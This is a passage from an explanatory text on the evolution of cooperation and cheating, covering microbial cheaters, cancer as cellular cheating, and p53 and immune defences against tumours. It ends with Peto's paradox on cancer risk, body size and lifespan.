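| 13 | 99% | 1% |

The cheaters gain in every round, including those in which the population is close to dying out.

Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer showed in 2003 that cheaters could drive laboratory populations of *Myxococcus* to extinction. In a later experiment, Fiegna, Velicer and colleagues mixed a cooperative strain with an obligate cheater and put the mixture through repeated rounds of starvation. The cheater spread quickly until there were too few cooperators to exploit, and the population crashed to very few spores.

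In the fourth round, however, a mutation in one of the surviving cheaters restored its ability to make spores, creating a strain the researchers named Phoenix. It outcompeted both the cheater and the original cooperator at every frequency they tested, and apparently replaced them both. The recovery surprised biologists, because a broken developmental system would seem hard to repair. The population was also lucky, because if the mutation had arisen a little later, there might have been no survivors.

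### Policing that evolved in the laboratory

In 2011, Pauline Manhes and Velicer tested whether cooperative *Myxococcus* could evolve resistance to cheaters. Their cheater lacked a working copy of *csgA*, a gene for a signal that cells pass by contact and need to form spores. They put a cooperative strain through 20 rounds of development with this cheater, replacing the cheater with unevolved cells each round. By the end, the cooperators had evolved to do better than the cheaters in mixtures.

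Manhes and Velicer then mixed three strains: the evolved cooperator, the cheater and the original cooperator. The original cooperator made more spores when the evolved one was present, but only if the cheater was there too. The evolved strain was therefore suppressing the cheater, which also helped the original cooperator. Manhes and Velicer compared this to policing in animal societies.

The comparison is fair as far as the effect goes. But the original strain was not a separate partner during the 20 rounds, so selection could not have favoured the evolved strain for helping it. Selection favoured suppressing the cheater, and this helped others as a side effect. The cheater also had no chance to evolve a response.

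In 2007 Guokai Chen, Olga Zhuchenko and Adam Kuspa described sentinel cells in *Dictyostelium* slugs, which move through the slug taking up bacteria and toxins. The slug leaves these cells behind as it crawls, along with what they have collected. They resemble simple immune cells, but their known function is to protect the slug from infection and poison, not from cheating amoebae.

### How much cheating happens in nature

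Nobody has isolated an obligate cheater from the wild in either species, although such cheaters evolve readily in the laboratory. The most likely reason is high relatedness, which repeatedly groups obligate cheaters with their own kind, where they fail. High relatedness is much less effective against facultative cheaters, which lose opportunities to cheat but suffer no penalty when grouped only with their own kind. Apparent facultative cheating is common in both species when researchers mix wild strains.

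However, a strain that produces more than its share of the spores is not always cheating. A strain that makes many small spores may leave no more descendants than one that makes fewer, larger ones. Some strains may also do badly together because their signals do not match, without either exploiting the other. If wild fruiting bodies rarely contain more than one strain, the ability to win in mixtures may have had little effect on how these microbes evolved.

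*Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* (Saxer, Brock and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment on whether winning strains of *Dictyostelium* win by cheating. The researchers mixed eight wild strains and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low relatedness for ten rounds of social development. A single strain prevailed in every high-relatedness population, and the same three strains predominated in every low-relatedness one. Relatedness affected which strains survived, but differences in cheating did not explain the result. Strains also compete for bacteria while they live as single cells, and one that feeds or divides faster can take over without cheating.

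## How a damaged cell stops itself from becoming a cancer

The cells of an animal's body start out with nearly identical DNA, but they mutate as they divide. A human cell copies about six billion letters of DNA at each division, and a few errors get through. Sunlight and tobacco smoke cause more mutations. Most mutations have no effect, but occasionally one lets a cell divide when it should rest or survive when it should die, and that cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours. Some of those descendants pick up further mutations, and the ones that grow fastest take over. Cancer results from this natural selection among the body's cells.

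*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) lists five things that cells in a body do for one another: they limit their own division, die when necessary, specialise, share resources and maintain the material around them. Cancer cells can cheat on all five. Tumours normally die with their host, so selection among a person's cells doesn't affect how prone their children are to cancer (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025, *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*). But selection among animals has favoured defences against cancer, because animals that died young of it left fewer offspring.

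### Why cancer takes several mutations

In 1953 Carl Nordling noticed that cancer deaths among men rose with roughly the sixth power of age. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, checked this for 17 types of cancer in England and Wales, using deaths between the ages of 25 and 74. For cancers of the digestive organs, the exponent ranged from 4.97 to 6.48. With an exponent of 6, a 70-year-old's risk of death is 64 (2⁶) times that of a 35-year-old.

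A steep curve like this would appear if a cell had to go through several rare changes, often called hits, before it became cancerous. Suppose it needs *k* changes in a fixed order, each with a small chance *u* of happening in any year. The chance that one particular change has happened by age *t* is about *ut*. The chance that all *k* have happened, and in the right order, is about (*ut*)^*k*/*k*!. New cancers appear at the rate at which this chance grows, which is

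*u*^*k* *t*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!.

A sixth-power curve therefore implies seven changes. If the changes have different probabilities, the product of those probabilities replaces *u*^*k*. A defence that makes any one change ten times rarer then makes the cancer ten times rarer, and a cell lineage that loses the defence loses that tenfold protection.

The curve is weak evidence for the number seven. Armitage and Doll noted that fewer changes could produce it if one of them became more likely with age, and that deaths from strokes and stomach ulcers rise similarly. Lung, breast and prostate cancers did not fit the sixth power well, and Armitage and Doll attributed this to changes in smoking and hormones. *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis* (Yasui and Liu, 2025) found that models with 7, 10 and 13 changes fitted pancreatic cancer data about equally well.

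Yasui and Liu also doubt that each person's risk keeps climbing. Among people who have had cancer in one kidney, the rate of new cancer in the other stays constant for decades. They suggest that precancerous cells build up and then level off, after which cancer depends on one last, very rare change. This would also explain why precancerous growths are so common. One study they cite found an average of 13 per cubic centimetre of pancreas, or hundreds in a whole organ, yet few people develop pancreatic cancer.

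DNA sequencing gives a more direct count. *Pan-cancer analysis of whole genomes*, which covered 2,658 tumours, found an average of four to five driver mutations per tumour, which are mutations that help a cancer develop. It found none in about 5% of tumours, so some drivers are probably still unknown. The multistage model still explains why cancer usually takes decades to develop, but the number of stages varies.

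### From damage to arrest or death

A cell's first defence is to repair its DNA before an error becomes permanent. DNA has two strands that carry matching information, so if one is damaged, enzymes can cut out the faulty part and rebuild it from the other. Breaks through both strands are harder to mend correctly. Some whales seem to repair their DNA unusually well.

A cell that divides before it has repaired its DNA passes the damage on. The protein p53 prevents this. Cells make p53 constantly, but another protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction, so there is normally very little of it. DNA damage sets off signals that stop MDM2 from binding to p53, which then accumulates. *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes* (Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2002) reports that p53 in the kidneys of mice rose sharply within four hours of exposure to radiation.

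p53 works by switching on other genes. One of them makes p21, a protein that blocks the enzymes driving cell division. If the cell repairs the damage, p53 falls again and the cell can go back to dividing. If the damage persists, the cell may enter senescence, in which it stays alive but never divides again. p53 can also switch on genes that start apoptosis, and the cell then takes itself apart. Its genes lose almost nothing by this, because the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of nearly all of them. Severe damage makes death more likely, but the outcome also depends on the type of cell.

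Mice that lack Ku80, a protein needed to rejoin broken DNA, age early, and their cells soon stop dividing in a laboratory dish. Cells that lack both Ku80 and p53 do not stop early. So p53, rather than the unrepaired damage itself, stops the cells that lack only Ku80.

### Limits on runaway growth

Cells can also divide only a limited number of times. The ends of chromosomes, called telomeres, consist of repeated DNA that codes for no proteins. Cells cannot copy a DNA strand all the way to its tip, so telomeres shorten at each division. When they become too short, the cell responds as it would to broken DNA, and p53 helps trigger senescence. Human connective-tissue cells grown in a dish stop after about 50 divisions, but disabling p53 lets them divide for longer.

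A limit of fifty divisions can restrain a tumour because many of its cells are lost as it grows. Without those losses, 50 doublings of a single cell would make about 10¹⁵ cells, more than a human body contains. According to *Clonal evolution*, a review of how cancers evolve, cancer cells can double every one or two days, but tumours take about 60 to 200 days to double because most of the cells die or stop dividing. If cells divide every two days and the tumour doubles every 100, a lineage that keeps dividing goes through 50 divisions while the tumour doubles once. Most cancers therefore need a way to maintain their telomeres, usually by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens them.

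Growth-promoting mutations can also trigger arrest by themselves. The gene *Ras* encodes a protein that relays growth signals, and some mutations leave it permanently switched on. When researchers put such a mutant into normal mouse cells, the cells at first divided faster, then became senescent through a process that depended on p53. Persistent growth signals make the cell produce a protein called Arf, which blocks MDM2, so p53 accumulates even if the DNA is intact.

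As in the amoeba mutants without *dimA*, the same mutation brings both an advantage and a penalty. Laplane and colleagues explain that many mutations trigger apoptosis in a cell with working p53 but stop being harmful to the cell once p53 is gone. Other penalties don't kill the cell. Ågren and colleagues note that many tumour-promoting mutations in blood stem cells also make those cells more likely to turn into types that no longer divide. The mutant lineage then tends to die out.

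### How tissue layout limits the damage

In 1975 the biologist John Cairns asked how tissues such as the lining of the gut, which replace their cells every few days, avoid being overrun by faster-growing mutants. Part of his answer was the way the tissue is laid out. The gut lining has many small pits called crypts, each with a few long-lived stem cells at the bottom. The stem cells' descendants divide a few more times, move up and are lost from the surface within days.

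Suppose a stem cell divides into another stem cell and a daughter that goes on to divide ten times. This makes 1,024 cells for the surface through 1,024 divisions, but normally a copying error can stay in the tissue only if it happens when the stem cell itself divides. Errors in the other 1,023 divisions disappear when the cells are shed, unless a mutation keeps a cell from maturing and leaving. Crypts also keep stem cells apart, so a mutant that takes over one crypt cannot easily spread to the next. Cairns also proposed that stem cells keep the older DNA strands at each division and pass the newly copied ones, with their errors, to the short-lived daughters.

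*Mechanisms that clear mutations drive field cancerization in mammary tissue* (2024) describes how researchers tracked normal and mutant cells in the milk ducts of mice. The mutant cells lacked working copies of p53 and *Brca1*, a gene involved in DNA repair. Both kinds of cell followed a similar pattern. Most mutant cells disappeared because they were short-lived. Many of the self-renewing mutants also disappeared during the reproductive cycle, when remodelling of the ducts randomly replaced some self-renewing cells with the offspring of others. But the same process could help the few mutants that survived by chance to spread through large stretches of the duct, until its shape held them back.

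Small groups of stem cells have another drawback. In a small group, chance has more influence over which cells persist, and selection has less. Hindersin, Werner and colleagues (2016), in *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?*, point out that this makes it harder for fast-growing mutants to take over, but easier for harmful mutations to accumulate. Crypts can also divide, so a mutation that makes a whole crypt multiply can spread without the mutant cells leaving their crypt. Laplane and colleagues suggest that some benign growths in the colon form this way.

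### Losing one copy of a guard

People inherit two copies of most genes, including those that suppress tumours. Children with the inherited form of retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, are born with one faulty copy of a tumour suppressor gene in every cell, so each cell needs only one more mutation to lose its protection. In the non-inherited form, a single cell must acquire both mutations.

Suppose a developing eye has ten million cells at risk, and each copy of the gene has a one-in-a-million chance of mutating in each cell. A child born with one faulty copy would have about ten cells with no working copy. Among children born with two good copies, about one in 100,000 would have even one such cell.

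Inherited mutations in TP53 cause Li-Fraumeni syndrome, a rare condition in which people often develop cancer in childhood or early adulthood. According to *p53 as an intervention target for cancer and aging*, most mice with no p53 develop cancer at about six months, usually in the immune system or connective tissue. Mice with one working copy develop it later, and their tumours have often lost that copy too. In Tyner and colleagues' colony, over 80% of the mice with one working copy developed life-threatening tumours, compared with over 45% of normal mice.

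### When cells stop too readily

A laboratory accident suggested that more p53 activity can do harm, even though it seems to protect against cancer. Tyner and colleagues were trying to change a single letter of the mouse p53 gene when one copy lost its first half. The rest of that copy could produce a fragment that seemed to make normal p53 more active. None of the 35 mice with this mutation developed a life-threatening tumour, and only two had small ones.

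They nevertheless died sooner, with a median lifespan of 96 weeks compared with 118 for their normal littermates. By 18 months almost all had lost weight and developed hunched backs. At two years their bones were thin, their livers, kidneys and spleens were 25% to 40% lighter than normal, and their wounds healed slowly. Many of the old mice died from a standard dose of anaesthetic. Tyner and colleagues proposed that stem cells had stopped dividing too soon, so the organs could no longer replace lost cells.

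The mutants' early deaths do not explain their resistance to cancer, because more than half of the normal mice's tumours appeared while many of the mutants were still alive. The resistance also disappeared when the mice had no normal copy of p53 for the fragment to act on. The ageing is harder to interpret, because the mutation also removed neighbouring DNA, including at least part of another gene, and Tyner and colleagues never detected the fragment in the animals' tissues. *Survival of irradiated recipient mice after transplantation of bone marrow* reports that another group's mice of the same strain were fat and had straight spines. But mice that made a different shortened p53 also resisted cancer and aged early, which makes it more plausible that p53 affects ageing.

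Later experiments showed that extra p53 activity can protect mice from tumours without making them age early. Researchers gave "super-p53" mice an extra normal copy of the gene, together with the DNA that controls when it is active. These mice resisted tumours and did not age early. Mice with low levels of MDM2 did not age early either, and mice with extra copies of both p53 and Arf lived longer than normal, according to *Metabolic Regulation by p53 Family Members*. The difference is probably timing. In the super-p53 mice, p53 rose further than usual when there was damage, but stayed low otherwise. In Tyner and colleagues' mice, it was probably too active all the time.

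*The Changes in the p53 Protein across the Animal Kingdom* describes patients with an inherited fault in MDM2 who aged prematurely and whose cells broke down p53 too slowly. A strong response to damage therefore seems safe as long as the cell can turn it off. Elephants, which have many extra copies of TP53, may also benefit from a strong response that their cells can turn off.

### When the guard itself mutates

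Self-enforcement acts before a damaged cell has multiplied, and it doesn't depend on other cells detecting the damage. It can fail because each cell makes its own p53, and the mutations that p53 guards against can also destroy p53. A cell that loses p53 keeps dividing with damaged DNA, which gives it an advantage over its neighbours and makes its descendants accumulate mutations faster.

TP53 is the most frequently mutated gene in human cancer. *Insights for precision oncology from the integration of genomic and clinical data* (2024), a study of 13,880 patients in England, found mutations in the tumours of 39.0% of them. The figure was above 70% for several types, including the most common serious form of ovarian cancer and a major form of lung cancer. An older survey of 3,281 tumours of 12 types, summarised in *Tumor-Agnostic Therapy*, found mutations in 42% overall and in 95% of serous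 ovarian cancers. Some papers report mutations in more than half of all tumours, but the figure depends on which cancers a study includes. Tumours with an intact TP53 gene may still have disabled p53, for example by making too much MDM2.

A mutation in one copy of the TP53 gene can do more damage than losing that copy. p53 proteins work in groups of four, and many mutations produce a faulty protein that still joins these groups. If half of a cell's p53 is faulty and the groups form at random, only (1/2)⁴, or one in 16, of the groups contain four normal proteins. In the 2024 study, about two-thirds of the patients with a TP53 mutation had at least one that changed a single building block of the protein, the kind most likely to have this effect.

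The response may also weaken without any mutation in TP53. After irradiation, old mice had less p53 activity than young ones, and fewer of their spleen cells died. If human cells also lose p53 activity with age, the defence is weakest when damaged cells are most common. Once a cell can no longer stop itself, the body depends on neighbouring cells and the immune system to remove it.

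## How neighbouring cells and the immune system remove cancer cells

When a cell has lost its internal defences, its neighbours can still push it out of the tissue, and immune cells can kill it.

### How cells remove their neighbours

Biologists first saw cells eliminate one another in fruit flies with a mutation called *Minute*, which damages one copy of a gene for the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery. A fly made entirely of *Minute* cells develops slowly but forms normal organs. When *Minute* cells sit among normal ones, however, they die where the two kinds touch, as *Tumour–host interactions in Drosophila* explains. Whether a cell lives therefore depends partly on its neighbours, an effect biologists call cell competition.

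Lavalou, Kulakova and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of cellular fitness and cell competition*, review the evidence that cell competition also happens in mammals. In early mouse embryos, more than a third of the cells in the layer that forms the body die naturally. These cells tend to have more active p53 than the survivors, and their genes for making protein are less active.

Normal cells can also expel a cell whose *Ras* gene is permanently switched on. In sheets of kidney cells grown in a dish, a receptor on the normal cells binds to a protein on the mutant's surface. The normal cells then contract and squeeze the mutant out of the sheet, a process called extrusion. Extrusion works less well in obese mice and in mice on a high-fat diet, and more of the *Ras* mutants remain in their guts and pancreases.

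Cell competition favours the cells that compete best, whether or not they are good for the body. *Physical traits of supercompetitors in cell competition* describes mutants that eliminate normal cells. Crowding, for example, kills cells with high p53 activity more easily than cells with low activity. This helps the body when p53 is active because a cell is damaged, but it also means that a cell with no working p53 can displace its healthy neighbours. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* cites an argument that many tumour mutations serve mainly to hide weaknesses that would otherwise lead neighbouring cells to remove the mutant cell.

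### Mutant clones that remove tumours

Healthy tissue in older people contains many mutant cells that have displaced their neighbours. Each cell in the lining of the human oesophagus gains about 40 mutations a year, according to *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. Clones that spread because of a mutation that benefits the cell cover less than 10% of the lining in people in their twenties, but as much as 80% in people over 60. ScienceBlog's *Your Oesophagus Is Already a Battleground* describes a study of more than 10,000 cells from six older adults, in which over half the cells had mutations linked to cancer. The most common were in *NOTCH1*, a gene that normally prompts a cell to mature and leave the dividing layer. Cells without it stay in that layer longer and keep dividing.

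Most of these people never develop cancer of the oesophagus, and an experiment on mice suggests that the mutant clones may be part of the reason. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, gave mice drinking water containing a carcinogen found in tobacco smoke. Ten days after treatment ended, each oesophagus contained hundreds of microscopic tumours, some with only about 20 cells. A year after treatment, the average was about one per oesophagus.

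The researchers ruled out several explanations for the loss of the tumours. The tumour cells were not dying and were dividing normally. Immune cells were no denser inside the tumours than around them, and mice without a working immune system formed and lost tumours at the same rates as normal mice.

The remaining explanation was competition from the surrounding mutant cells. The researchers switched on a gene that blocks Notch signalling in scattered cells of the normal lining, which gave those cells a strong competitive advantage. Tumours then disappeared faster, in proportion to how far the new clones had spread. A drug that blocked Notch signalling across the whole tissue took away the mutant clones' advantage over the tumours, and fewer tumours disappeared. Of the tumours that survived for a year, more than 98% had mutations in *Notch1*, the gene *Atp2a2*, or both.

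The published version of the study, *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*, calls these tumours pre-malignant, meaning they were not yet cancers. It is unknown whether such tumours are removed this way in people, although Colom and colleagues found similar tiny growths in healthy human tissue. The proportion that disappears is uncertain even in mice. Skrupskelyte, Rojo Arias and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Precancerous niche remodelling dictates nascent tumour persistence* and reported that more than a third were lost, though they also write that most tumours disappear.

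Their study explains how some tumours survive. Stress signals from the cells of certain new tumours cause fibroblasts beneath them, the cells that build supporting tissue, to respond as if to a wound and surround the tumour with a protein scaffold. Ten days after treatment with the carcinogen, 199 of 296 tumours had no scaffold. By eight months, 65 of the 79 tumours the researchers examined had one, because most of those without it had disappeared. Healthy cells never exposed to the carcinogen grew like tumour cells when the researchers placed them on a scaffold. The University of Cambridge reports that far fewer tumours survived when the team blocked the signals between the tumour and the fibroblasts, and that early human cancers of the oesophagus have similar scaffolding.

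It is doubtful whether the mutant clones count as police. They spread at the expense of both normal cells and tumours, much like the bumblebee workers that eat rivals' eggs and lay their own. Removing tumours may only be a by-product of this spread, in which case it isn't enforcement under Ågren and colleagues' definition. It is still useful, because *Notch1* mutants grow poorly as tumours. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that the mutants spread through normal tissue, behave almost normally once they have filled it, and impair tumour growth.

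### How immune cells recognise a cancer cell

The immune system uses more specific evidence. Most cells constantly cut up some of their own proteins and display the fragments on their surface, held by a protein called MHC class I. Each killer T cell has a receptor that fits only a few of the possible fragments. The body destroys most developing T cells that bind strongly to its own normal fragments, so when a mature T cell binds strongly, it has probably met something new, such as a fragment from a virus or a mutated protein.

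The T cell then multiplies, and its descendants kill cells that display the same fragment, largely by triggering apoptosis. These T cells also release interferon gamma, a signal that slows tumour growth and makes cells display more fragments, as *Invariant Natural Killer T Cells in Cancer Immunotherapy* describes.

A cancer cell could escape T cells by removing MHC class I from its surface, but this would expose it more to natural killer cells, another type of immune cell. Some of their receptors respond to signs of stress on a cell, while others bind MHC class I and hold the killer cell back. Natural killer cells therefore usually kill a stressed cell that lacks MHC class I but not one that displays it normally.

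### Evidence from mice and people

Immunologists largely abandoned the idea that lymphocytes, which include T cells, prevent tumours. They did so mainly because nude mice, which have no thymus and so few T cells, developed no more spontaneous tumours than normal mice. Later work, described in *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (2001), showed that nude mice still have some working T cells.

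That paper, by Vijay Shankaran, Robert Schreiber and colleagues, helped to revive the idea. Three years earlier, *Demonstration of an interferon γ-dependent tumor surveillance system in immunocompetent mice* (Kaplan, Shankaran and colleagues, 1998) had shown that interferon gamma helps to control tumours. The 2001 study added mice that lacked the gene *RAG2* and therefore had no T cells or antibody-making B cells. After a dose of carcinogen, these mice developed tumours sooner and more often than normal mice. They also developed more tumours without carcinogen as they aged. By 15 to 16 months, 35% had intestinal cancer and 15% had lung cancer, according to *Exposure of Immunogenic Tumor Antigens in Surrendered Immunity*.

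Washington University's *Four Key Findings* reports that mice lacking both *RAG2* and the receptor for interferon gamma did not get significantly more tumours than mice lacking only one of them. Schreiber concluded that the two are probably part of the same defence, in which interferon gamma makes tumour cells recognisable to lymphocytes, which then kill them.

The researchers also transplanted tumours between mice. *Cancer immunotherapy in progress* reports that tumours from normal mice grew in every normal mouse that received them, but normal mice rejected 40% of the tumours that had developed in mice without lymphocytes. Both kinds grew equally well in mice without lymphocytes, so the rejected tumours were not simply weaker. The normal donor mice had probably already destroyed the tumours that were easiest to recognise, so only the others grew large enough to collect.

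In 2007 Catherine Koebel, Schreiber and colleagues tested whether the immune system can also stop a tumour growing without destroying it. They gave mice a low dose of carcinogen and waited 200 days, by which time some had small, stable lumps. They then used antibodies to remove the mice's T cells and interferon gamma. About half of these mice developed full tumours at the site of the lumps, compared with only a few of the untreated mice, according to Lab Online's *Editing cancer with the immune system*. Some tumours still grew when the researchers waited up to 400 days.

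A control experiment makes it unlikely that new tumours started during that time. *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that the same antibodies had no effect in mice that lacked lymphocytes from the start. The stable lumps also contained abnormal, slowly dividing cells that formed tumours in mice without immune defences. Doctors have occasionally seen something similar in people, when a donated organ carried a hidden cancer that grew in the recipient.

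Organ recipients also provide the best human evidence that the immune system helps control cancer, because they take drugs that suppress T cells for as long as they have the organ. They develop cancer about twice as often as other people of the same age and sex, but the increase varies greatly between cancers. Kaposi sarcoma, caused by a herpesvirus, becomes dozens of times as common. Rates of squamous skin cancer, lip cancer and some lymphomas also rise steeply, while rates of breast and prostate cancer barely rise.

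Viruses cause many of the cancers that increase most when immunity is weakened, so a good part of the immune system's protection probably comes from controlling infections. Skin cancers have many mutations from sunlight, which give T cells more altered fragments to recognise. But some immunosuppressive drugs also make skin cells more vulnerable to sunlight, so weaker immunity doesn't explain the whole increase in skin cancer. People with inherited immune defects also get more cancers, including lymphomas and stomach cancer. *Does the Immune System Naturally Protect Against Cancer?* cautions that these conditions affect only about one birth in 10,000, too few to measure the risk well.

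### How policing selects for tumours it cannot detect

Schreiber and colleagues called the whole process cancer immunoediting and divided it into elimination, equilibrium and escape. In elimination, immune cells destroy the new cancer cells. Any that survive may remain in equilibrium with the immune system for years, as *25 Years of Cancer Immunoediting* describes, while their unstable genomes keep producing new variants. In escape, a variant that is hard for immune cells to recognise grows and spreads.

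Suppose an abnormal growth has ten million cells, 100 of which no longer display an altered fragment. Suppose also that each immune attack kills 99% of the cells that still display the fragment and none of the others, and that no cells divide between attacks.

| Attacks | Cells with the fragment | Cells without it | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
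| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

T cells can remove nearly all of a growth, leaving almost only cells that they cannot recognise. A more effective attack would leave a remainder that is even harder to recognise. The tumours that doctors find are therefore a poor guide to how many the immune system removes. *T‐Cell Immunity and Lung Cancer* repeats an estimate that thousands of malignant cells arise in a person every day, but nobody can count the ones that disappear.

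Tumours escape the immune system in several ways. *Human biomarker navigator* (2026) lists reduced display of MHC class I, recruitment of cells that suppress immune responses, and higher levels of PD-L1, a surface protein that restrains T cells. A tumour can also lose only some types of MHC class I molecule. It may then hide a protein fragment that would expose it to T cells, while keeping enough MHC class I to hold back natural killer cells.

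Meng and Wang (2026), in *Therapy-induced immunoediting and the evolution of cancer immune escape*, argue that cancer drugs, like natural immunity, may clear the cells that the immune system can detect and favour those that evade it. They see the period when few cancer cells remain as a chance to find and treat them before they multiply again.

### Why the immune system holds back

T cells have receptors, called checkpoints, that weaken their response. One of these, PD-1, binds to the protein PD-L1. Healthy cells make more PD-L1 when their tissue is inflamed, which limits the damage that T cells do there. Tumour cells that make PD-L1 get the same protection. Another checkpoint, CTLA-4, acts mainly when a T cell first becomes active.

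Checkpoint drugs are antibodies that block these receptors or PD-L1. The goal is to return an escaped tumour to equilibrium or, ideally, eliminate it. In some patients, these drugs have controlled advanced melanoma or lung cancer for years. They don't help when T cells have nothing to recognise.

Checkpoint-blocking drugs can also cause autoimmune disease, most often in the skin, gut, liver, lungs and hormone glands, and in rare cases fatal inflammation of the heart. In the CheckMate 067 trial in advanced melanoma, 55% of patients who received drugs against both PD-1 and CTLA-4 had severe side effects, compared with 16% of those who received only the PD-1 drug. The T cells that attack the patient's organs were there before treatment, but the checkpoints had been holding them back. Mice born without CTLA-4 die within weeks as their own T cells invade their organs.

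The body also restrains T cells with other cells, called regulatory T cells. *The impact of regulatory T cells on carcinogen-induced sarcogenesis* describes an antibody that reduces the number of regulatory T cells and helps normal mice reject tumours. The antibody did not protect mice that could not make interferon gamma, so the regulatory cells had probably been restraining the defence that Kaplan and colleagues identified.

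Rare mistakes matter here, as they do when honeybees remove eggs. Suppose T cells could attack three trillion of a body's cells, a million of which are cancerous. If they kill every cancer cell but also one in a million healthy cells, they kill three healthy cells for each cancer cell. A honeybee queen can soon lay another egg, but the body replaces some cells poorly or not at all. Patients whose T cells destroy the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas usually need insulin for life.

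### A cancer that spreads between Tasmanian devils

Tumour cells would normally die even if they reached another body, because MHC molecules differ so much between individuals that T cells attack most foreign tissue. This is also why organ recipients need drugs that suppress the immune system. In Tasmanian devils, a species of marsupial, tumour cells can spread from one animal to another and survive.

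In 1996 observers first noticed Tasmanian devils with large tumours on their faces. The tumour cells all descended from the cells of one devil, and they spread when devils bite each other. The disease has since killed more than half of the wild population. Cheaters normally die out with the group they exploit, but this lineage, like the Cape bee clone, survives by spreading to new groups.

Ågren and colleagues attribute the tumour's spread between devils to their low MHC diversity, which makes one devil's cells look less foreign to another's immune system. This is probably only part of the reason, because devils do reject skin grafts from other devils. The original tumour's cells also display almost no MHC class I, so T cells have little to recognise. Natural killer cells should respond to cells with so little MHC class I, but their response is evidently too weak. The tumour cells still have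 the MHC class I genes, and interferon gamma can make them display the molecules again in the laboratory. Ågren and colleagues add that devils seem to be evolving resistance.

### Policing and self-destruction compared

Unlike self-destruction, policing has to wait for a difference that other cells can detect.

| Defence | What it responds to | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | Damage or persistent growth signals inside the cell | Mutations in *TP53* or related genes |
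| Neighbouring cells | Weakness compared with adjacent cells | Mutations that make a cell more competitive, or a sheltering scaffold |
| T cells | Unfamiliar protein fragments | Loss of the fragment or its display, PD-L1, suppressor cells |
| Natural killer cells | Signs of stress with little MHC class I | Keeping part of the display, or hiding signs of stress |

A mutation that disables p53 inside a cancer cell leaves the T cells outside it intact, so the cancer cell still has to hide from them, suppress them or survive their attack. T cells can also multiply and remain in the body for years after recognising a protein fragment, whereas a cell that has lost p53 has no good way to regain it.

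These defences would work best if they failed independently. Suppose one precancerous cell in 1,000 escapes self-destruction (apoptosis), and one in 100 of those escapes the immune system. Only one in 100,000 then survives both. But T cells kill largely by triggering apoptosis in their target, so a mutation that disables apoptosis can protect a cell from both defences. If a quarter of the cells that escape self-destruction have a mutation that also protects them from the immune system, about one precancerous cell in 3,900 survives both, roughly 26 times as many. Mice without working copies of Fas or TRAIL, two proteins that immune cells use to trigger apoptosis, develop blood cancers faster.

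The loss of p53 can also help the immune system, because some of the extra mutations that follow create new protein fragments that T cells can recognise. But these mutations also produce more variants of the cancer cells, and one of them may escape the T cells.

Policing by neighbouring cells and policing by the immune system may overlap. In fruit flies, immune cells help kill the losers of ordinary cell competition much as they kill tumour cells, according to *Epithelial cell competition is promoted by signaling from immune cells*.

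Once a cell loses its internal defences, its fate depends heavily on its neighbours. *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* describes an experiment in which researchers switched on a *p53* mutation in scattered cells of the mouse oesophagus. In otherwise healthy tissue, the mutants took over most of the lining within a year. In mice that had received a carcinogen, they covered only 5.5%, because other mutant clones were already competing for the space.

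## Does cancer risk rise with body size and lifespan?

Any dividing cell could start a cancer, so an animal with more cells should run a higher risk, and a longer life gives each cell more time to become cancerous. This holds within a species, where taller people get more cancer than shorter ones and large dogs get more than small ones. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that it doesn't seem to hold between species. People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet their risk of cancer is not vastly higher. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017) traces it to his work on mice exposed to a carcinogen, whose risk depended on how long the exposure lasted.

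### What the number of cells predicts

Suppose every cell has the same small chance *p* of becoming malignant over some period, and one malignant cell is enough to cause cancer. Each cell stays healthy with probability 1 − *p*, so all *C* cells in the body stay healthy with probability (1 − *p*)^*C*. The animal's risk of cancer is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*C*.

Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, illustrates this with a *p* of one in a million.

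| Cells in the body | Predicted share of animals with cancer |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% |

Real animals have far more cells than in this example, so *p* must be far smaller, but the curve has the same shape. In the mouse colony that Tyner and colleagues studied, more than 45% of normal mice developed life-threatening tumours. The formula gives 45% if a mouse develops 0.6 cancers on average. With 1,000 times as many cells and the same risk per cell, a person would develop about 600 cancers on average.

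Risk should also rise with lifespan. In the multistage model, a cell needs several rare changes to become cancerous, and risk rises with roughly the sixth power of age. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives a rough formula in which risk is proportional to body mass times the sixth power of lifespan. By this formula, living 30 times as long multiplies the risk by about 700 million, on top of the factor of 1,000 for the extra cells.

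Lynch also compares the elephant with the rock hyrax, its closest living relative, which weighs 3.6 kilograms. About 4.5% of each get cancer. The elephant is some 1,300 times heavier, and Lynch's figures imply that it lives about three times as long, which raises the predicted risk another thousandfold. For the two species to have the same risk, elephants must be more than a million times better at preventing cancer than the formula assumes. (Lynch gives 13 million, but the weights he uses yield about 1.4 million.)

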